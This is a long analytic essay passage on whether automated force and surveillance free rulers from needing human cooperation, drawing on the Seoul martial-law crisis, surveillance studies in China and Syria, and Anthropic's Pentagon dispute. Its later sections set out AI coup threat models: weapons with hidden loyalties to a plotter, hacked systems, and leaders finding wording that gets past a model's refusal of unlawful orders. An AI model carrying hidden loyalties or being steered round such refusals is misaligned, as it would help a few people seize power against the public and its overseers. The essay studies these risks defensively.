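Tokson uses these events to show what would be lost if force were automated. In one incident, a party spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked him whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. But there is no sign that anyone had ordered him to shoot her. According to *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (최, 2026), a report on the commanders' trial, one general had told his men to go unarmed, and the martial law commander had forbidden the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds. Soldiers had been ordered to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, and they carried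 out that order half-heartedly. An obedient machine with the same orders might have prevented the vote, but it would not necessarily have killed anyone.

Many people did obey. Colonel Kim Hyun-tae's soldiers broke the parliament's windows and cut off its power, and a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison (The Korea Times, *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role*, 2026). The police chief did not arrest the lawmakers Yoon wanted detained, but he sent officers to keep them out of parliament.

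Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said three days after the declaration of martial law that he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). But in September 2026 a court found that he had played the leading part in sending his troops into parliament and trying to stop the vote, and sentenced him to nine years in prison.

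The same court credited the lack of violence to field officers and soldiers who did as little as possible, and to the citizens who stood in their way. South Korea's Constitutional Court had reached a similar conclusion when it removed Yoon in April 2025. The soldiers may have had motives besides conscience. Semafor's *South Korea’s military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) suggests they remembered how the country had prosecuted people who took part in earlier coups. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026, and an appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

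### Time to find someone else

Xu refused more plainly than almost anyone in the other three cities, but he achieved the least. This was partly because the governments had different amounts of time to replace the people who held back.

| Crisis | Who held back | How openly | Time to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | Police and party commanders, many militiamen | Quietly, or with permission | Minutes, once the march had begun |
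| Beijing | A general | Openly | 16 days before the shooting |
| Manila | Marine and helicopter commanders | Balbas by stalling, Sotelo openly | Hours |
| Seoul | Airspace controller, field officers, military lawyers | Mostly by delay or legal objection | 2 hours 35 minutes before the vote |

Officers' delays gave lawmakers in Seoul time to climb the parliament fence and rebel troops in Manila time to gather supporters. In Beijing, however, the leadership had more time than its opponents and could draw on an army of about three million.

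Machines that carried out orders automatically would shorten these delays, but better preparation would too. Yoon's commanders gave their officers only broad instructions, according to The Diplomat (2025), which made it easy for Kim Moon-sang to stall by asking a reasonable question.

### Refusal at a desk

Kim Moon-sang never had to face a crowd. Officials like him can obstruct a government by asking for a form, losing a file or putting a letter in a drawer.

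In September 1972, President Richard Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the head of the US tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of people who had worked for or given money to Nixon's election opponent. Dean wanted the service to investigate them. Walters took the list to his superior, Treasury secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in his safe and in 1973 gave it to a congressional committee, whose staff found no evidence that the service had acted on it. The White House needed the tax service to carry out the audits, and Shultz, the only person who could easily have overruled Walters, supported him.

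Military lawyers in Seoul also objected to orders. Won reports that Colonel Yoon Bi-na and all six of her colleagues in the counterintelligence command's legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers. A legal officer at the army's 1st Corps advised that a related order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops, while other corps did.

Quiet refusal was more common than open refusal in these crises. Balbas stalled and the militiamen stayed at home, whereas only one civil servant resigned over martial law in Seoul, according to The Star's *How South Korea's brief martial law upended lives* (2025). Nobody has counted such quiet refusals across many countries. Counting them would be difficult because officials who lose a file on purpose want it to look like an accident, and if the government later falls, officials who were merely slow may claim they were resisting.

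Automation arguably removes some of this quiet refusal before it removes the soldier's. Yoon's side wanted to find 14 politicians and other prominent people. Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), a translation of the Constitutional Court's ruling, describes how the counterintelligence commander asked the deputy head of the intelligence service to locate them. The deputy did not help, and neither did the police chief. A commander who could search phone locations and street cameras from his own office would not have needed either man, though he would still have needed soldiers to make the arrests.

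Similarly, a compliance officer's warning could not stop the debts that Robodebt issued without her involvement. But automation can also make a refusal harder to overcome. Software that cleared flights only for a stated purpose would have turned the helicopters away, as Kim did, and a general's anger would not have changed the result. Whether such a refusal holds depends on who can override the software and how many people have to agree. Automation also gives technicians new ways to obstruct orders, such as deleting a name from a register, though this is riskier than deliberately losing a sheet of paper if the system logs every change.

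### Defections and the success of protest campaigns

Four famous crises can't show how often refusal works. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, judging each campaign's success by comparing its stated aims with the outcome. Major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

Defections are part of Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation. They argue that soldiers have more to answer for if they fire on unarmed people, and can join an unarmed opposition without fearing that it will kill them. Their 2011 book on the same data, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, found that defections by security forces raise a campaign's chance of success by 60%, according to a review in E-International Relations. If that is a relative increase, a campaign with a 40% chance would go to 64%. Levine adds in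 his notes on the book that 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns brought about such defections.

Stephan and Chenoweth define a defection as withdrawing support from the government, for example when soldiers or civil servants stop obeying and leave their posts. A colonel who stalls by continually repositioning his guns might not count. Their figures may therefore leave out much of the refusal that mattered in Manila and Seoul.

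A link between defections and a campaign's success also doesn't show that one caused the other. Soldiers may defect because they can see that the government is weak and losing. Suppose there are 100 campaigns. The 50 against weak governments succeed 70% of the time and the 50 against strong ones 20%, whether or not soldiers defect. If soldiers defect in 40 of the campaigns against weak governments and ten of those against strong ones, campaigns with defections will succeed 60% of the time and the rest 30%, even though the defections had no effect.

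| | Weak governments | Strong governments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns with defections | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Of these, successful | 28 (70%) | 2 (20%) | 30 (60%) |
| Campaigns without defections | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Of these, successful | 7 (70%) | 8 (20%) | 15 (30%) |

In this example, campaigns with defections succeed twice as often as those without, even though the defections have no effect. Researchers can adjust for signs of weakness such as a poor economy, but they can't easily measure what soldiers expect to happen.

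The order of events within a single crisis is more helpful. Kim Moon-sang first refused clearance 19 minutes after the declaration, when nobody knew how the night would end, and Sotelo joined a small and badly defended group of rebels, so neither man was plainly abandoning a lost cause. In Leipzig the retreat came after the crowd had gathered, which fits the sceptical explanation better.

The data end in 2006, and nonviolent campaigns have since succeeded less often. Chenoweth wrote in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions begun since 2010 had succeeded. Rulers may have learned how to keep their forces loyal.

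### Buying and choosing loyal enforcers

One of many older ways to prevent refusals is to use troops from elsewhere, who have no relatives in the crowd. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, which rules a mostly Shia population, has long kept Shia citizens out of most of its security forces and recruited Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan. When mass protests broke out in 2011, those forces stayed loyal, and about 1,500 soldiers and police arrived from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to support them. Stephan and Chenoweth accept that a movement could have less influence over opponents who differ from it in religion, culture or language.

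Rulers can also set one force to watch another. Saddam Hussein kept a Republican Guard to protect him from the Iraqi army, and a Special Republican Guard to protect him from the Republican Guard. China relies more on party discipline. Torigian thinks the leadership punished Xu partly as an example to others, and he describes continuing purges of senior officers under Xi Jinping. Xi has said the party survived in 1989 because the army stayed loyal.

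Rulers can also buy soldiers' loyalty, until someone else offers more. In AD 193 the praetorian guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne to Didius Julianus, who ruled for nine weeks. Syria's Bashar al-Assad combined pay with ethnic selection, filling his best units with Alawites, members of his own religious minority. They stayed with him through years of civil war while tens of thousands of other soldiers deserted. In late 2024 the army collapsed in less than two weeks, despite a 50% pay rise for career soldiers that Assad announced a few days before he fled.

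These methods show that a ruler needed the cooperation only of enough people he could buy or select, so automation can help him long before it replaces all his guards. Suppose a government needs 200,000 police and soldiers to control a country but trusts only 80,000 of them. If machines reduce the number it needs to 80,000, it can dismiss everyone it doubts and pay the rest two and a half times as much without spending more on wages. But each of them then does two and a half times as much of the work, so the government loses much more capacity if a few hundred stay at home, as the militiamen did in Leipzig.

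## Whether surveillance reduces the force a government needs

Detecting opposition early could make a ruler less dependent on enforcers long before robots can replace any of them. Two police officers can arrest the organiser of a protest at her home. If they miss her and 50,000 people join the protest, the government may need thousands of officers, and it has to worry about whether they will obey.

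### How a few arrests could stop a protest

People are more willing to protest when others are already doing so. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model on this idea in 1978. Suppose 100 people share a grievance. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, a third once there are two, and so on, up to someone who waits for 99 others. All 100 end up protesting. But if police detain the second person beforehand, the first protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two.

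Xu (2020) uses similar reasoning in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* to explain how dictators spend money. A protest needs committed opponents to start it and moderate ones to give it numbers. Because people hide their views, a dictator often can't tell the two groups apart, so he has to keep the moderates content with welfare and public services that everyone receives. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, detaining them costs less than providing those benefits.

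Xu describes how this works for petitioners, people who travel to a higher authority to complain about local officials. When a petitioner on a Chinese police blacklist books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, software alerts the local police, who send a few officers to stop him.

Arresting a few organisers deters everyone else only if they fear the same treatment. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people censor themselves because someone might be watching, so the fear affects even those who aren't being monitored. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate. But people frightened by arrests also learn to hide their views, which makes the next organiser harder to find. Xu suggests that governments therefore publicise a few cases and keep quiet about the others.

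### Face recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether face recognition prevents unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as calls to boycott.

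Police bought more face recognition software in the three months after unrest. Simply comparing places with more and less of it is therefore misleading, because the places with the most software would tend to have the most unrest even if the software worked.

The researchers used the weather to get around this. When there was unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) had unrest too. Because police purchases can't change the weather, the researchers could test whether weather that normally favours unrest had less effect where police had already bought more face recognition.

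It did. The table shows how much unrest rose, in standard deviations, when the weather became one standard deviation more favourable to it. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies.

| What local police had already bought | Rise in unrest |
|---|---|
| Average amount of face recognition | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation more | 0.69 |
| Average on a combined measure of face recognition and cameras | 0.91 |
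| One standard deviation more | 0.34 |

Extra face recognition cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and face recognition with cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference, perhaps because footage is of little use to police who can't search it.

Although the weather is close to random, the purchases are not, and a police force that bought face recognition may have changed its methods in other ways at the same time. Beraja and colleagues found no similar effect from face recognition bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals, and accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. These checks make other explanations less likely but do not rule them out. The face-recognition result is also statistically fragile, since it is significant only at the 10% level in two of four versions. It concerns unrest in favourable weather, so the study does not show that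 places with more face recognition had less unrest overall.

Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought surveillance software, and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs instead of patrols. This is the most direct sign that surveillance can replace enforcers. But a department that already planned to recruit less might have bought the software for that reason.

### More detentions and bigger police budgets

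Xu found that surveillance raised police spending. The first phase of China's Golden Shield Project gave police population databases, identity checks at places such as hotels and stations, and tools for monitoring the internet. About 40 prefectures finished this phase by 2005 and some 280 finished later. Xu used difference-in-differences to compare how spending changed in the two groups. If spending in both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, a gap that opens after 2005 can be attributed to the project.

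Counties in the early group later spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than the comparison predicted. A second method, which accounts for each county's spending the year before, gave 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits. Neither includes much of the cost of the Golden Shield itself, because the central government paid most of it.

The two groups had moved in parallel before 2005, which supports Xu's interpretation. However, Xu identified the early group from awards that the security ministry gave police bureaus for completing the project well, and ambitious police chiefs may have been better at both finishing projects and getting larger budgets.

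The second phase added street cameras, which 660 counties and city districts tried out in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu estimates that each then detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, compared with an average of 0.13. That is roughly 63 extra detentions a year across all 660. The true number is probably higher, because the figures come from human rights groups' lists, which miss cases. Even so, the increase fits a strategy of acting against a few people.

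By 2017, the pilot counties no longer detained more people than the others. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras.

Xu measured detentions and budgets but not protests, so the results don't show that the detentions prevented anything. In the early group, security spending rose by about 29 million yuan more per county than it otherwise would have, while welfare spending rose by about 31 million yuan less. This suggests that surveillance replaced benefits and required more policing.

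The two Chinese studies conflict less than they seem to. Xu's spending data end in 2007, before police had much face recognition. A budget can also grow while recruitment falls if the remaining staff are better paid or better equipped. Surveillance could also increase the work of detectives while reducing the need for riot police, and neither study counts the two separately.

### Targeted killing in Syria

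A government willing to kill on a large scale, as Syria's was, can use such information to choose whom to attack. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes, 2020) argues that leaving the internet on lets a government gather this information from people's messages, particularly in areas it doesn't fully control. Cutting the connection makes it harder for opponents to organise, but the government loses that information.

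Gohdes used a machine-learning program to sort more than 60,000 records of killings by the Syrian government into targeted and untargeted killings. According to her early figures (Gohdes 2014), about one in four killings was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none. A CPH Tech Policy Brief summarising her later book adds that online surveillance mattered less where the government had its own people on the ground. Such surveillance can replace local informers, whom a government must spend years recruiting and then trust.

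The government chose when to cut the internet, often during an offensive, so the fighting could explain both the shutdowns and the indiscriminate killing. The figures are therefore weaker evidence of cause than the Chinese weather study. They are also weak evidence of how much force the government needed. Even with full internet access, about three-quarters of the killings were untargeted, and the government was still using a large army to fight a civil war.

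### Blank paper, bicycles and live fire

China's protests of 2022 began on 13 October, when banners calling for freedom, elections and the removal of Xi Jinping appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. Weber writes that Peng Lifa, the man believed to have hung them, is reportedly still in detention. Police could easily deal with a single protester, though they hadn't stopped him from hanging the banners.

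On 24 November, a fire in a high-rise in Ürümqi, in the far west, killed ten people. Many Chinese people blamed the covid lockdown for the deaths. Thousands of people protested in several cities, and the largest protests were in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres from Ürümqi. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which had no forbidden words for censors to find. There was no single organisation whose leaders police could have arrested beforehand.

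Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but it may have let the government use less force. Police who can identify people later have less reason to detain them all in the street. They can let a crowd go home and visit its members one at a time, as officials did after these protests. It is unclear how much this reduced the use of force, because the government also gave the protesters much of what they wanted when it eased the covid restrictions in December.

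In 2024, students rode hired bicycles overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng to eat dumplings for breakfast. They were not protesting, and many carried the national flag. Officials had watched the rides for weeks, but a program designed to identify opponents of the government would detect few in such a crowd. When the riders blocked the highway in early November, the authorities quickly ended the rides. Hire companies announced that they would lock bicycles taken outside the permitted area, an access restriction that works as easily on a large crowd as on one person.

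Iran's government needed far more force. In January 2026, protests spread to all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that millions of people took part, in the largest protests since 1979, and that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. They say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Estimates differ widely, and the government's own is far lower, but even a tenth of that number would be about 3,000 deaths. If they are right about the militias, Iran's rulers brought in men from outside the country, as Bahrain's had in 2011.

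Anastasopoulos and Lian count the uprising as a failure of surveillance because street cameras did not keep people at home. But the cameras they discuss were there to catch women who didn't cover their hair, so the uprising is a poor test of a system designed to find organisers. It is better evidence that a government can own a lot of surveillance equipment and still depend on men who are willing to shoot.

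### Why large crowds are different

Granovetter's model can also explain why arrests that work in an ordinary month fail after a shock. Suppose news of a deadly fire makes all 100 people bolder, so that each needs ten fewer companions than before. Now 11 people will protest without waiting for anyone. Detaining one or two of them no longer helps, because those who remain are enough to draw in everyone else. Police would have to detain at least 11 people to stop the protest from spreading, and do so before most of them had done anything suspicious.

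Punishment is harder to scale up than identification. Suppose a city's police can detain 200 people a night. If 400 people protest, each has a 50% chance of arrest, but if 40,000 protest, the chance falls to 0.5%. Cameras might record every face, but detaining everyone at the same rate would take 200 nights. The government could punish only some of the protesters or block everyone's travel by computer, but neither would clear the street that evening.

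Surveillance therefore works best on small groups and on people the police already know, and the studies fit this pattern. Xu's petitioners were already on a blacklist, and most of the unrest that Beraja and colleagues counted was local. Their data end in 2020, two years before the blank-paper protests, so they can't show whether face recognition would have the same effect on a nationwide movement.

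Fear of surveillance may also fade. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people in China more likely to follow everyday rules, partly because they watch themselves and one another. The effect weakens as people get used to being monitored and learn that punishment is rare. If so, a government would need enforcers to keep punishing some people and maintain the fear.

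### Protests that never happened

A list of well-known cases will make surveillance look less effective than it is. Its failures are famous because crowds filled the streets, but if police stop an organiser from boarding a train, nobody may ever learn what she was planning. Some successes are recorded, but the warning about the teachers' strike in Miyi, for example, came from human informants.

Protest counts alone can't show whether surveillance reduces dissent. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, cite the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests, as showing that public dissent kept rising while surveillance expanded, but they accept that surveillance may be suppressing other dissent. Suppose protests rise from 1,000 to 1,200 a year, but unpaid wages and land seizures would have caused 2,000 without surveillance.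 Surveillance would then have prevented 800 protests even though the count rose. The count could also rise because researchers got better at finding protests.

The weather study is valuable because it predicts how much unrest to expect in a prefecture under given conditions and compares the prediction with what happened. Without such a comparison, a government can wrongly credit its cameras for calm that rising wages produced. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that frightened people pretend to be loyal, so a quiet country may be angrier than its rulers think.

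The number of enforcers a government needs depends on the largest unrest it has to control, so even a reliable count of prevented protests would not be enough to determine it. Suppose surveillance prevents 95 of every 100 local protests, each of which would have taken 200 officers to control. The government can manage an ordinary month with far fewer police. But if it dismisses the rest and a national uprising then requires 50,000 officers, it would not have enough. If it keeps them in reserve, it still has to pay them and worry about their loyalty.

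## Which step decides when human cooperation is no longer needed

A government can automate most of the labour of enforcement and still need people to obey, because the people it depends on most may do little in an ordinary year. Police spend most of their hours on routine cases, for example, but the government may depend more on soldiers held in reserve for an uprising. The amount of work a step takes therefore doesn't show whether someone there can stop the process.

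### Hours of work per case

The average human work in a case is a sum over the steps of the enforcement chain:

hours per case = Σ (share of cases that reach the step) × (hours the step takes) × (1 − share of the step that is automated)

In this invented example, every case takes two hours to detect, one hour to identify and one hour to decide. Physical force takes ten hours, including travel and paperwork, but at first only 2% of cases reach that step.

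| Step | All by hand | First three steps 95% automated | The same, but half of all cases need force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Identification | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Decision | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Force | 0.2 | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| Hours per case | 4.2 | 0.4 | 5.2 |

Automating the first three steps removes about 90% of the work. Force then makes up half of the remaining labour, up from 5% of the original total, although officers use no more force than before. Automating force alone would have saved only 0.2 hours, so a government that mainly wants to save wages has little reason to start there.

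This holds only while most people comply. The partly automated system takes as much work as the manual one did when 40% of cases need force, and more when half do.

Automated detection also finds more cases. By hand, 100,000 cases take 420,000 hours of work, including 20,000 hours spent on force. If cameras catch a million people and the first three steps are automated, the total is 400,000 hours, including 200,000 spent on force. The agency would need ten times as many officers to make arrests, unless it let most cases go, as often seems to happen when someone breaches the conditions of an electronic tag.

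### When one refusal is enough

Suppose an order requires everyone in a group to comply, and each person independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all n people comply is 0.9^n, which is 59% for five people and 0.5% for fifty.

Armies regularly carry out unpopular orders, even though on these assumptions large groups would almost always fail to. One reason is that a commander can usually do without a few soldiers. If he needs only 40 of the 50, the chance that enough comply is 99%. The airspace controller in Seoul could cause more delay than any one rifleman, because the helicopters needed his clearance.

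Another reason is that people don't refuse independently. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so each tries to join whoever he thinks the others will support. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Some call the senior officers together and tell them that everyone has agreed, and if nobody objects, each officer takes the silence as proof that the others support the coup.

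In the extreme case, all fifty soldiers follow the same rumour, so they all refuse one time in ten and all comply the rest of the time. Each soldier still refuses 10% of the time, but the whole group now complies 90% of the time instead of 0.5%. The chance that all fifty refuse also rises, from almost zero to 10%. The ruler faces refusal on fewer occasions, but when it happens he could lose his whole force.

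Small crews are easier to select and to watch. If a ruler can find people who each refuse only 1% of the time, all members of a crew of five will comply about 95% of the time, and all members of a crew of fifty about 60% of the time. A commenter on the political science blog Duck of Minerva describes how this could apply to remotely operated riot-control robots. The operators would be few, digital records would show what each of them did, and a handful of armed loyalists could guard many unarmed operators in one building.

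However, five operators can agree to stop work more easily than fifty, and each is harder to replace at short notice, so a ruler who depends on a small crew has to choose its members carefully.

### Force as the deciding step

The most common answer is that a ruler stops needing cooperation when machines can use force, because he can then compel everyone else. The researcher Heather Roff made this argument about autonomous weapons in a 2016 post, the post that the comment about robot operators was replying to. She starts from a theory by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others that leaders survive by rewarding a "winning coalition", the supporters whose backing they can't do without. Weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves would need no rewards and would not change sides, so a leader who had them could intimidate his coalition instead of rewarding it.

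Roff considers the objection that every government needs institutions, and that the people in them want something in return. She accepts this but replies that every known system of oppression has relied on human beings, so past experience may be a poor guide to one that does not. She also accepts that people may eventually rise up against such a system. Her argument is weakest on the weapons, because she counts the soldiers a ruler would no longer have to pay but leaves out the technicians he would still need.

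Davidson thinks a ruler may need to automate only part of the army. If 10% of military systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough. This follows from Singh's theory, in which a plotter only has to look like the winner.

Forethought's coup report describes four ways to get control of such weapons. A leader could have them designed to obey him, a developer could give them a hidden loyalty, and someone could hack them or secretly build a separate force. Only the first clearly favours a sitting ruler. The others would let somebody else turn his own weapons on him or build better ones, so a ruler who replaced his palace guard with such weapons could end up depending on programmers much as he had depended on the guards.

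Force may not be sufficient either. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana whose leaders handed power back because dissatisfaction was so widespread. They had the soldiers, but the country did not function well without everyone else's cooperation. He adds that sufficiently powerful AI could replace people who refuse to cooperate. If so, a ruler who automated force would no longer need soldiers, but he would still need the rest of the population to cooperate until he had automated much of the economy as well.

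### Decisions and surveillance

Officials who make decisions can also stop an order, and may have more opportunities to do so than soldiers. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce neglected rules only against his opponents. Forethought is especially concerned about institutions that exist to check the government, such as electoral commissions, where employees can now refuse orders or alert the public.

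Where software carries out the penalty, as it did with some Robodebt debts, the decision is the last step at which a person can refuse to take part. Once a government has automated that decision, it can impose such penalties without most human cooperation, and without robots. But these penalties work only on people who have something to lose from them.

Surveillance instead reduces the share of cases that reach the last step, physical force. If early warnings cut that share from 2% to 0.5% in the invented example, force takes an average of 0.05 hours per case instead of 0.2. The government still needs forces in reserve for protests it fails to predict.

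Surveillance could help a ruler more if he used it on his own enforcers. In Davidson's account, a minority can take over an army because the majority cannot safely find out that they are the majority. Officers who know someone reads their messages would find it even harder to learn which colleagues also want to refuse. This could protect a sitting ruler against a coup or help a new one keep power after one. The effect is an inference from the theory and would be hard to measure, because officers who say nothing may simply be loyal.

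### The people who keep the machines running

The remaining answer is that cooperation is always needed, because machines only shift the need to the people who build, power, repair and instruct them. The formula above leaves out their work. If 50 technicians each work 2,000 hours a year on a system that handles a million cases a year, they add 0.1 hours per case. That is a quarter of the 0.4 hours in the automated example, and it would be far more in a small system.

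How much power these workers have depends on how soon a stoppage would affect enforcement. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Group | When a stoppage would be felt | How a government could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operators | Within minutes | Select and watch a small crew |
| Power workers | Within hours, or days with generators | Use troops or emergency laws |
| Mechanics | Within weeks | Train its own, or keep spare machines |
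| AI developers | Within months, if existing software still runs | Change supplier |
| Chip makers | Within months or years | Stockpile; most advanced factories are abroad |

A soldier who refuses an order can affect events that night, but a chip maker's refusal may only limit what the government can do next year. Most of these workers also don't know which cases their work supports. An electrician who objects to a deportation can't cut power to the police computers without affecting other people.

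Governments can coerce such workers, with mixed results. In 1944, concentration camp prisoners built V-2 rockets for Nazi Germany in an underground factory. Some sabotaged their work, and guards hanged many prisoners, but the factory still produced thousands of rockets. In Iran, the army forced striking oil workers back to their jobs in November 1978, but they struck again the next month and the shah left the country in January. Iran's income depended on its oil fields, which needed thousands of skilled workers who could stop work together.

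Coercion works best when a guard can tell whether the work is good. He can see that a generator is running, but not whether a programmer has left a fault in the targeting software. Forcing mechanics to work also makes the government dependent on guards again. Automated weapons could guard the mechanics instead, but somebody would have to maintain those weapons too. This dependence on people ends only when machines can do the repairs, which is much harder to achieve than building a robot that can arrest people.

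A government that buys a system from abroad also needs the cooperation of the supplier's workers. Poland signed a five-year contract in November 2026 for Maven, a battlefield analysis system made by Palantir. Its defence minister said Poland would hold "all the keys" because the servers and data would stay with its armed forces. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about the company, objects that this does not settle who updates the software or what Poland would do if it wanted to end the contract early. France said in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a domestic supplier.

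Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes further, arguing that states will lose control of AI as they build it into their basic functions, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable. His argument is theoretical, based on the idea that legal categories don't fit autonomous software. His more practical point is that companies' systems become harder to remove as more departments use them.

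### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic refused the US government's terms for using its Claude models. Anthropic had worked with the Pentagon since June 2024, and its chief executive writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

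In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, but objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough. Better models could remove its objection to the weapons. Amodei has separately worried that drone swarms would carry out illegal orders that soldiers might refuse, but the statement did not give this as a reason.

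The government considered forcing Anthropic to provide its technology before deciding to exclude the company. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Hegseth, the defence secretary, proposed using the Defense Production Act to do this. Days later, on 27 February, he announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which restricts the use of its products in military contracts.

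The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude, since it had also commissioned OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's Grok in 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. Replacing Claude still took time. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a report from March that Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it to support the bombing of Iran. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move away from Claude was nearly complete, a little over six months after the announcement.

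Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition required, and did not try to exploit the delay (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). Amodei also wrote that operational decisions belonged to the military, not to a private company. The dispute was therefore about the terms of future use. Anthropic said its exceptions had not affected any government mission, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a supplier switched off a system during an operation.

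In August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the label under one law, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. But in September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under another law by two votes to one. The first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

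The appeals court's reasoning could affect any supplier that builds limits into its software. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but treated the restrictions in Claude as grounds for the label. They said the definition of such a risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

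The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

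OpenAI also says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound at least as broad as Anthropic's, but their effect depends on how the contracts define the terms and who checks compliance. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that companies are badly placed to police government use, partly because contracts often bar them from keeping data.

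One supplier's refusal created months of work for the Pentagon but did not leave it without AI. Several suppliers refusing together would be harder to replace. Forethought suggests organising researchers at AI companies around shared limits, using individual pledges and boycotts. The proposal is modelled on the Federation of American Scientists, which people from the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. The researchers have bargaining power now because companies compete to hire them, but that power would weaken if AI takes over AI development, as Forethought expects in its coup report.

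### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If machines replace the people who might refuse orders, designers could try to make the machines refuse instead. Forethought's coup report recommends training AI systems to follow the law and not to take part in coups. Military systems trained this way would sometimes have to reject an order even when a commander insisted that it was legal. According to the report, current military systems only follow instructions, and their operators are left to judge whether those instructions are legal.

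A rule requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders is hard to write for the situations that matter most. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what is legal, and a leader could use AI to prepare a persuasive justification. In Seoul, even human officers with legal advice reached different conclusions about their orders. A system that refused too readily would also be of little use in a war, so armies have a reason to weaken the rule.

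Refusing to act can also favor one side. In Davidson's example, a plotter succeeds with 10% of the forces because the other 90% stay out of the dispute. A rule requiring military AI to do nothing when the law is unclear could produce the same result.

Fifty soldiers may have many different reasons to refuse an order, but fifty robots running the same model will probably all respond to it in the same way, so they would count as one person in the earlier calculation. They would all refuse an order that the model recognised as unlawful, but a leader who found wording that got past the model could use it on every robot. This is one reason to buy military AI from several developers, which Forethought also recommends as a protection against hidden loyalties.

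Other proposed rules would keep people in the process by limiting how much autonomous force one person commands or by requiring several people to approve its use. If five officials must all approve an order and each has a 10% chance of refusing, there is a 41% chance that at least one will refuse. If a leader can appoint officials who each have only a 1% chance of refusing, that falls to 5%. An approval rule therefore protects people only if someone other than the leader chooses the officials.

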